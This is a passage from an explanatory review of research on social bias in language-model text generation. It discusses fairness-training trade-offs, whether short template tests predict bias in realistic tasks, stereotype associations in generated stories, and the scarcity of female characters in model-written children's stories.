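The weight λ sets the strength of the correction. The fairness loss compares the model's internal representations of a text before and after a swap, such as "designer" for "accountant". In one version, embedding correction, training makes the two full representations more similar. In the other, sentiment correction, the representations first pass through a small sentiment classifier, so training mainly removes differences related to sentiment and leaves the rest of the meaning alone.

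Both methods reduced the gaps, and stronger corrections usually reduced them further. Sentiment correction cut the distance between people's ratings of text about Libya and Iceland from 0.291 to 0.155. But these are extreme cases, because Huang and colleagues chose their ten countries based on the especially positive or negative text the original model wrote about them. The ratings also can't show whether training removed prejudice about Libya or accurate statements about its wars.

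The text also became less relevant to the prompt. Huang and colleagues counted a continuation as relevant if a separate program scored its meaning as close enough to the prompt's. This measure correlated fairly well with human judgements (0.72). The table gives results for occupations in the news-trained model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

| Correction | Relevant continuations | Continuations that mention the occupation | Perplexity |
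|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 9.9% | 17.9 |
| Sentiment, weakest | 14.5% | 6.4% | 17.6 |
| Sentiment, strongest | 8.4% | 2.4% | 17.9 |
| Embedding, weakest | 12.8% | 5.6% | 17.6 |
| Embedding, strongest | 5.9% | 1.8% | 18.5 |

Under the strongest sentiment correction, the relevant share fell by more than half. Perplexity didn't change, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the drop.

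Huang and colleagues applied an even stronger embedding correction, then gave the resulting model a prompt about starting a new job as a sheriff and the same prompt about a designer, with the same random seed. The two continuations were almost identical, and neither had anything to do with the job. A model that ignores the term has no sentiment gap, so it is perfectly fair by their definition. They call it a special case of a fair model and recommend measuring relevance alongside fairness for this reason.

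The weakest sentiment correction left the share of relevant texts almost unchanged, both for countries (33.9% before and 33.7% after) and for first names (14.3% and 14.6%). Losing relevance matters more for some terms than for others. A text about a sheriff should differ from one about a designer, but it is less clear how a text about Emily should differ from one about Jake.

Instructions in the prompt are an easier way to reduce bias, but they can also increase it. Jeung and colleagues asked five models not to rely on stereotypes. Extreme responses became rarer in four of the models, but the average disparity between groups rose in all five. It rose from 0.120 to 0.185 for GPT-3.5, but by only 0.001 for Mixtral. In the stories Le Jeune and colleagues analyzed, an instruction to avoid stereotypical depictions reduced harmful associations, while one that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters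 didn't.

### From short prompts to real use

Few people ask a chat model to finish "The woman was known for". A sentiment gap on such a prompt could be real and unwarranted but affect no one, unless it predicts how the model behaves in ordinary tasks.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested this for another kind of bias, the association between gender and occupation, using three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. For the short tests, they measured how likely a model was to continue a fragment such as "accountant is" with a male or female word, and how well it identified whom "he" or "she" referred to in a sentence about two workers.

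They then gave the models three longer tasks for each of 40 occupations:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have that job
- a profile of an imaginary user with that job, of the kind product designers use
- a short paragraph for someone learning English

Bias in each task could plausibly cause harm. Stories may affect which jobs children think are open to them, and user profiles may affect whose needs a company designs for. Lum and colleagues generated 30 texts per occupation and task with each Llama model and 64 with each Flan-PaLM model, then used pronouns to classify the main character as male or female.

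The short tests and the three longer tasks used the same three measures of bias: the tendency to match gender stereotypes about jobs, the average distance from an even split between men and women, and the overall lean towards men. Among the Llama models, the middle size (13 billion parameters) was the least biased on all three measures in the short tests. In the longer tasks, it was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons, one for each measure in each task. Picking one of the three models at random would give three on average. The Flan-PaLM results were similar.

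The study is small. If short tests had an even chance of picking the right model, they would still get two or fewer of nine independent comparisons right about 9% of the time, and these nine overlap. The models are also old, and the study didn't measure sentiment. Still, its results don't support the idea that a short test can identify the fairest model for a real task. Sentiment gaps measured on short tests may well not carry over to real tasks either, since GPT-2's gender gap changed direction even between two kinds of short template.

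The objection to premise 5 therefore succeeds against a broad claim based on templates alone. The reply is to use templates to find problems and then test the task that matters. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* similarly treats tests like "The woman worked as" as general inquiries that can show where to investigate further. Rickman's study met premise 5 more directly by having models summarise real care records.

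Lum and colleagues found that results from three realistic tasks (bedtime stories, user profiles and English exercises) agreed with each other little better than they agreed with results from the short tests. A result from one realistic task is therefore evidence about that task, and a developer whose model has several uses needs to test each of them. Lum and colleagues also wrote their own prompts and note that prompts from real users would be better.

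### Equal sentiment, unequal stories

A model can also have no sentiment gap and still treat groups unfairly. One reason is that a group's average score combines the roles its members play with the sentiment of the text in each role:

average for a group = Σ (share of the group's texts in role r) × (average sentiment in role r)

Suppose a model makes 80% of its female characters nurses and 20% engineers, and does the reverse for men. If stories about both jobs have a sentiment score of 0.70, the average is 0.70 for both women and men. The sentiment gap is then zero, even though four out of five stories follow the stereotype.

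*StereoTales* shows that recent models have strong patterns of this kind. Le Jeune and colleagues collected more than 650,000 stories of about 200 words in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a religion or a low income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. They then used three language models to identify the character's other attributes in each story, including education, occupation and family status.

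An association counted if it was statistically significant and at least twice as common as expected. The measure is called lift:

lift = P(attribute b | attribute a) / P(attribute b)

Non-binary characters worked in the arts about 2.9 times as often as characters in general, and all 23 models showed this association. In 12 models, characters in business, finance or law were unusually often Jewish. Three models gave women administrative jobs unusually often.

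Le Jeune and colleagues found 1,580 associations and asked 247 people in the UK which ones reinforce harmful stereotypes. Every model had between 20 and 45 harmful associations, including models that do almost perfectly on older tests, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. A sentiment classifier could easily miss these associations, because a story about a non-binary painter can be as cheerful as one about a non-binary plumber.

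The exact counts are less certain than the overall finding. About eight people rated each association, and Le Jeune and colleagues called it harmful if the median rating was at least 4 out of 5. They describe this rule as cautious, but the link between low income and insecure work qualified with a score of only 3.0 in their published table. This probably means the raters were split. Nearly 90% of the raters were White, and they may have missed stereotypes familiar only in other countries. The study also doesn't establish what causes an association, since a pattern involving one attribute may come from another.

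Sentiment scores are even less useful when a group is missing from the text. In *Neutrality Bites*, a University of Washington study, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models write 23,800 very short stories about talking animals. The prompt gave the animal a line of speech and a destination, such as a river or a kitchen, but no gender. The researchers identified each animal's gender from the story's pronouns and compared the results with an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed a nearly identical prompt.

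| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |

Mistral's model produced nine female characters in 4,200 stories, and all nine were cats. Nine texts are too few to estimate a useful sentiment gap, and even if the model portrayed those cats positively, the stories would still have almost no female characters.

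Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character. That comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the people wrote only about a trip to the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the characters were female and 31.6% were male. About 8% of the characters with a gender were therefore female, compared with 25% in the stories people wrote. The respondents were also readers of a data-journalism site who chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

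In *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories (UW News, 2026)*, Walsh suggests that AI companies have almost erased female characters by using neutral language to avoid gender bias. She notes that this remains a hypothesis because researchers can examine most of these models only from the outside. The erasure matters for products such as Google's Gemini Storybook, which parents and teachers can use to make illustrated stories for children.

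Whether neutral characters make a set of stories less fair depends on whether the comparison uses the difference between the male and female shares or their ratio. OLMo 3 wrote so few male characters that they outnumbered female ones by only 8 percentage points, compared with 26 in the stories people wrote. But its ratio of male to female characters was 3.6 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for people. OLMo 3 is therefore much more balanced than the human writers by the difference and slightly less balanced by the ratio. GPT-5.1 is less balanced than the human writers by both measures, since its male characters outnumber its female ones by 63 points and by about 36 to 1.
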